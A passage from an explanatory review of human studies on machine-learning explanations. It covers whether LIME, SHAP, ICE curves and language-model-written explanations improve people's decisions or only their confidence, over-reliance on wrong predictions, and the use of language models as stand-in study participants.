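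LIME therefore raised the analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. The study included only three analysts, all from one setting, so the result may not hold elsewhere, and an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues in interviews that the explanations directed their attention to parts of the data, but that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features matched past decisions.

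LIME's settings may also have contributed. In the 2021 study, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP's used 89. One feature appeared in nearly 90% of LIME's explanations. If Jesus and colleagues kept the default kernel width, which is very wide with 111 features, LIME was describing something close to the average transaction and would list much the same features each time. With a narrower kernel, the analysts might have learned more about each case. But SHAP's more varied explanations didn't improve their decisions either.

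### Accepting wrong predictions

Added confidence is harmful if it leads people to accept wrong predictions, which researchers call over-reliance. Few human studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to test LIME itself. Several instead test explanations written by language models. These studies are only indirect evidence about LIME, because a fluent paragraph may persuade people in ways that a list of weights doesn't.

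In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased overall reliance on predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, so accuracy didn't improve. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules, which are closer to LIME, often do no better than the prediction alone.

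*From Text to Trust* (2025) gave people a language model's analysis while they predicted incomes or reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, compared several kinds of support and found that explanations written by a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words. It concluded that the form of support should match the task. In logical reasoning, a person can check each step of an explanation, but a list of feature weights is much harder to check.

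Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as stand-in participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies to see whether they ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. In a task about improving a classifier, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the human ranking, but only five did so clearly.

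Kenny and colleagues point out that a ranking of explanation types can be correct even if the stand-ins' scores are wrong, as long as their errors are similar for each type. When the differences between people's results are small, as they mostly are for LIME, a small difference in those errors can reverse the ranking. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also bypass the explanations. If a stand-in works out the answer from the case itself, its score doesn't show whether the explanation would have helped a person.

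### Reading ICE curves

Few studies have tested how well people use ICE curves. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) reports the most relevant test, in which 30 data science practitioners judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 hospital patients. For each patient, they first answered after seeing a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They answered again after also seeing an ICE curve for the most important feature, and a third time after a set of Shapley values and a second ICE curve were added.

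Accuracy rose from 52.2% at the first step to 65.8% at the last, with a smaller gain after the first ICE curve alone. Participants marked 23.1% of their answers as definite at the first step and 35.3% at the last. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, and its share fell from 12.8% to 5.2%, so part of the gain in accuracy came from participants being more willing to answer. Among those who gave an answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 69%.

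This suggests that ICE curves, together with other explanations, can help people judge individual predictions. But as in the husky study, no participants reassessed the predictions without seeing new explanations. The researchers also chose the patients for whom three experts agreed most about what the explanations showed, which probably made the task easier than usual. Half the predictions shown were wrong, but the model's overall accuracy was about 90%, so in ordinary use someone who accepted every prediction would be right far more often than these participants were.

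Other papers evaluate related displays. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compared curves with heat maps, but it always asked the questions about curves first, after a warm-up, which may have affected the result. *VINE* (2019) compared a new display with ICE plots by calculating how much information each contained. It left testing whether the new display is useful to data scientists for later work.

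*FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how features interact around one instance. All participants were experienced in machine learning, and nearly all knew partial dependence plots well, but they found the interaction display the hardest part to understand. A loan applicant or a patient may therefore need help reading the interactions in an ICE plot.
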